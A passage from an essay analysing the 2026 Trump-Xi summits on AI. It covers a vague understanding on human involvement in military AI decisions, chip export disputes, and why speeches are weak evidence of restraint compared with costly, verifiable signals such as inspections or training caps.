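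Bessent did mention the understanding in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would rule out a drone that chose its own target, while the second would allow many such drones as long as a general had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it would cover an officer who approved a list of a thousand targets in a minute.

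China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, because the White House also left out the AI dialogue in May. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In February 2026, both governments declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that about 35 other countries signed at a conference in Spain. If the understanding covers only major operations, it probably requires nothing beyond what both armies would do anyway.

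The understanding did not affect the competition over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports hand-holding and a brief hug between the leaders, but no resolution of their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad that week. Bessent told his interviewer that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that and the military understanding, presumably because the understanding would not slow those laboratories.

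### How far apart Xi and Trump are

In public, Xi Jinping sounds much more worried about AI than Donald Trump does. On the first day of talks in Washington, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) takes as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails. Earlier that month, he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

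The Chinese account of the Washington talks makes Trump sound more concerned about AI. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that he stressed the importance of continuing the dialogue and called AI a technology that bears on the future of humanity. He may well have said this in private and spoken differently in public to suit another audience. It also suited Beijing to report that Trump, who had visited in May and hosted Xi in September, shared Xi's concern.

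Xi and Trump are closer on AI capability than their language suggests. Xi asks for AI to stay under human control, which is compatible with making it as powerful as possible. Neither leader has proposed that his own country train weaker models. The limits Trump's government places on AI development are export controls aimed at China.

### Why Xi calls for safeguards

Xi may mean what he says about human control. He has repeated the point in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, and China's standards committee used similar language in guidance for Chinese developers, who were not a diplomatic audience. But concern about accidents would explain these statements just as well as fear of superintelligence. Such concern would lead China to want an incident channel and better tests, which are roughly what it has accepted.

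CSIS's explanation, that Beijing wants time and fewer restrictions, is more convincing than Dodge and Hochberg's claim that it wants a treaty to hold America back. A country that wanted such a treaty would presumably ask for limits on American training runs. According to Xinhua, Xi instead urged the two countries to combine their strengths "rather than guard against each other". That sounds like a request for fewer export controls, which would help China speed up.

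Some Chinese commentators make Dodge and Hochberg's argument in reverse. Asia Times reported in July that state media and others attributed the planned AI talks to American fear that China was gaining the advantage. If each side thinks the other wants to talk because it is losing, neither will take the other's safety warnings very seriously.

Concern for its reputation abroad explains China's public speeches better than it explains the channel. Xi looks responsible when he asks for safeguards and Trump refuses, particularly to the poorer countries China is trying to attract to its new AI organisation. A private warning to Washington would bring no such benefit. However, announcing the channel has already brought China good publicity, which it can keep without doing anything more.

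Xi also risks little by calling for international safeguards while Trump is in office, because Trump is unlikely to respond with a draft treaty. He may be sincere, but without such a response he has not had to choose between acting on his words and advancing China's AI programme.

### What a costly signal would look like

The worked example with a value of 10 for winning, 4 for mutual restraint and −50 for defeat or catastrophe helps explain why speeches are such weak evidence. Suppose an honest government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and would stop if its rival did. Both will stop if the rival believes this, which is worth 4 to the government, and both will race if it doesn't, which is worth −26, so being believed is worth 30.

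Now suppose that a dishonest government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and plans to race in secret. An open race is worth −20.6 to it, and racing while its rival stops is worth 8.8. Being believed is therefore worth 29.4, almost as much as it is to the honest government. Both governments have nearly the same reason to give speeches about human control, and both would sacrifice nearly as much to be believed. An expensive gesture, such as funding an international institute, would hardly help a rival tell them apart.

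In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between signals that bring a government an immediate loss and signals that bring a loss only if it goes back on its word. The second kind is more useful here. Suppose a government admits inspectors who have an even chance of discovering a secret project in time to restart the open race. Cheating is then worth −5.9 on average to a dishonest government, less than the 4 it would get from restraint. An honest government gives up some secrecy but can still do everything it planned.

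Giving up some of the means of cheating can work in the same way. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments paid attention because the Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe but did not need them to defend its own territory.

China could do several comparable things without a treaty. It could publish the compute used in its largest training runs and let foreign experts count the chips in one data centre. It could hold back a finished model that failed a safety test, and publish the results. Or it could propose a mutual ceiling on training, set below what its laboratories can already do, because a higher ceiling would require China to give up little while the chip shortage lasted.

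Buying fewer American chips would not signal restraint. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence. He attributes this to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, which would leave it freer to train large models later.

A good signal can be much stronger evidence than a speech. In the earlier example, an observer who saw a 20 percent chance that China would accept a real limit raised that estimate only to 23 percent after hearing its officials' statements. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that China opened a data centre to inspectors, and that a willing government would do this half the time and an unwilling one only 5 percent of the time. The observer's estimate would then rise to about 71 percent. China did nothing between 2023 and 2026 that was nearly as strong a signal.

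### What the American refusal implies

In 2026 the elected US president opposed regulation, while China's unelected president asked for safeguards, although neither offered a cap. This suggests that authoritarian rule was not the main obstacle to an agreement, since in that case the democracy should have been offering one and the autocracy refusing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her explanation applies equally to both governments, however they choose their leaders.

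American policy has also changed without a change of regime. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. The trillion-parameter run in the first section would slightly exceed that threshold. The order did not limit training, but it still required more than Trump wanted, and he revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. American policy seems to have depended more on who governed than on the kind of regime. The same may be true of China, where nobody knows what Xi's successor would think about restraining AI.

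Two countries are too few to settle the matter, especially since they differ in more than their politics. The United States leads in AI, and a leader usually has less to gain from a limit that lets others catch up. Trump's refusal may therefore reflect the American lead rather than democracy. If China took the lead, Xi might lose his enthusiasm for talks.

The talks have not yet covered inspectors, whistleblowers or secret data centres. Regime type should matter most when negotiators reach these subjects, and could still prove decisive then, because a closed government has more to hide and its people are less able to expose what it hides.

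The talks also haven't shown how China would respond to a serious American offer, which is the most important unknown about China. No American president has publicly proposed a mutual numerical limit on training with a way to verify it. China hasn't proposed one either, which is some evidence against the view that its leaders are frightened of superintelligence. But if they expected the United States to refuse, they had little reason to reveal how much they would give up.

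An American president who proposed a limit on AI would also have to be ready for Xi to accept it. In May 1955 the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted much of a Western plan for reducing armed forces. The United States was no longer sure that it wanted its own terms, and by September it had withdrawn support for its earlier proposals.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the remaining business for that meeting is tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
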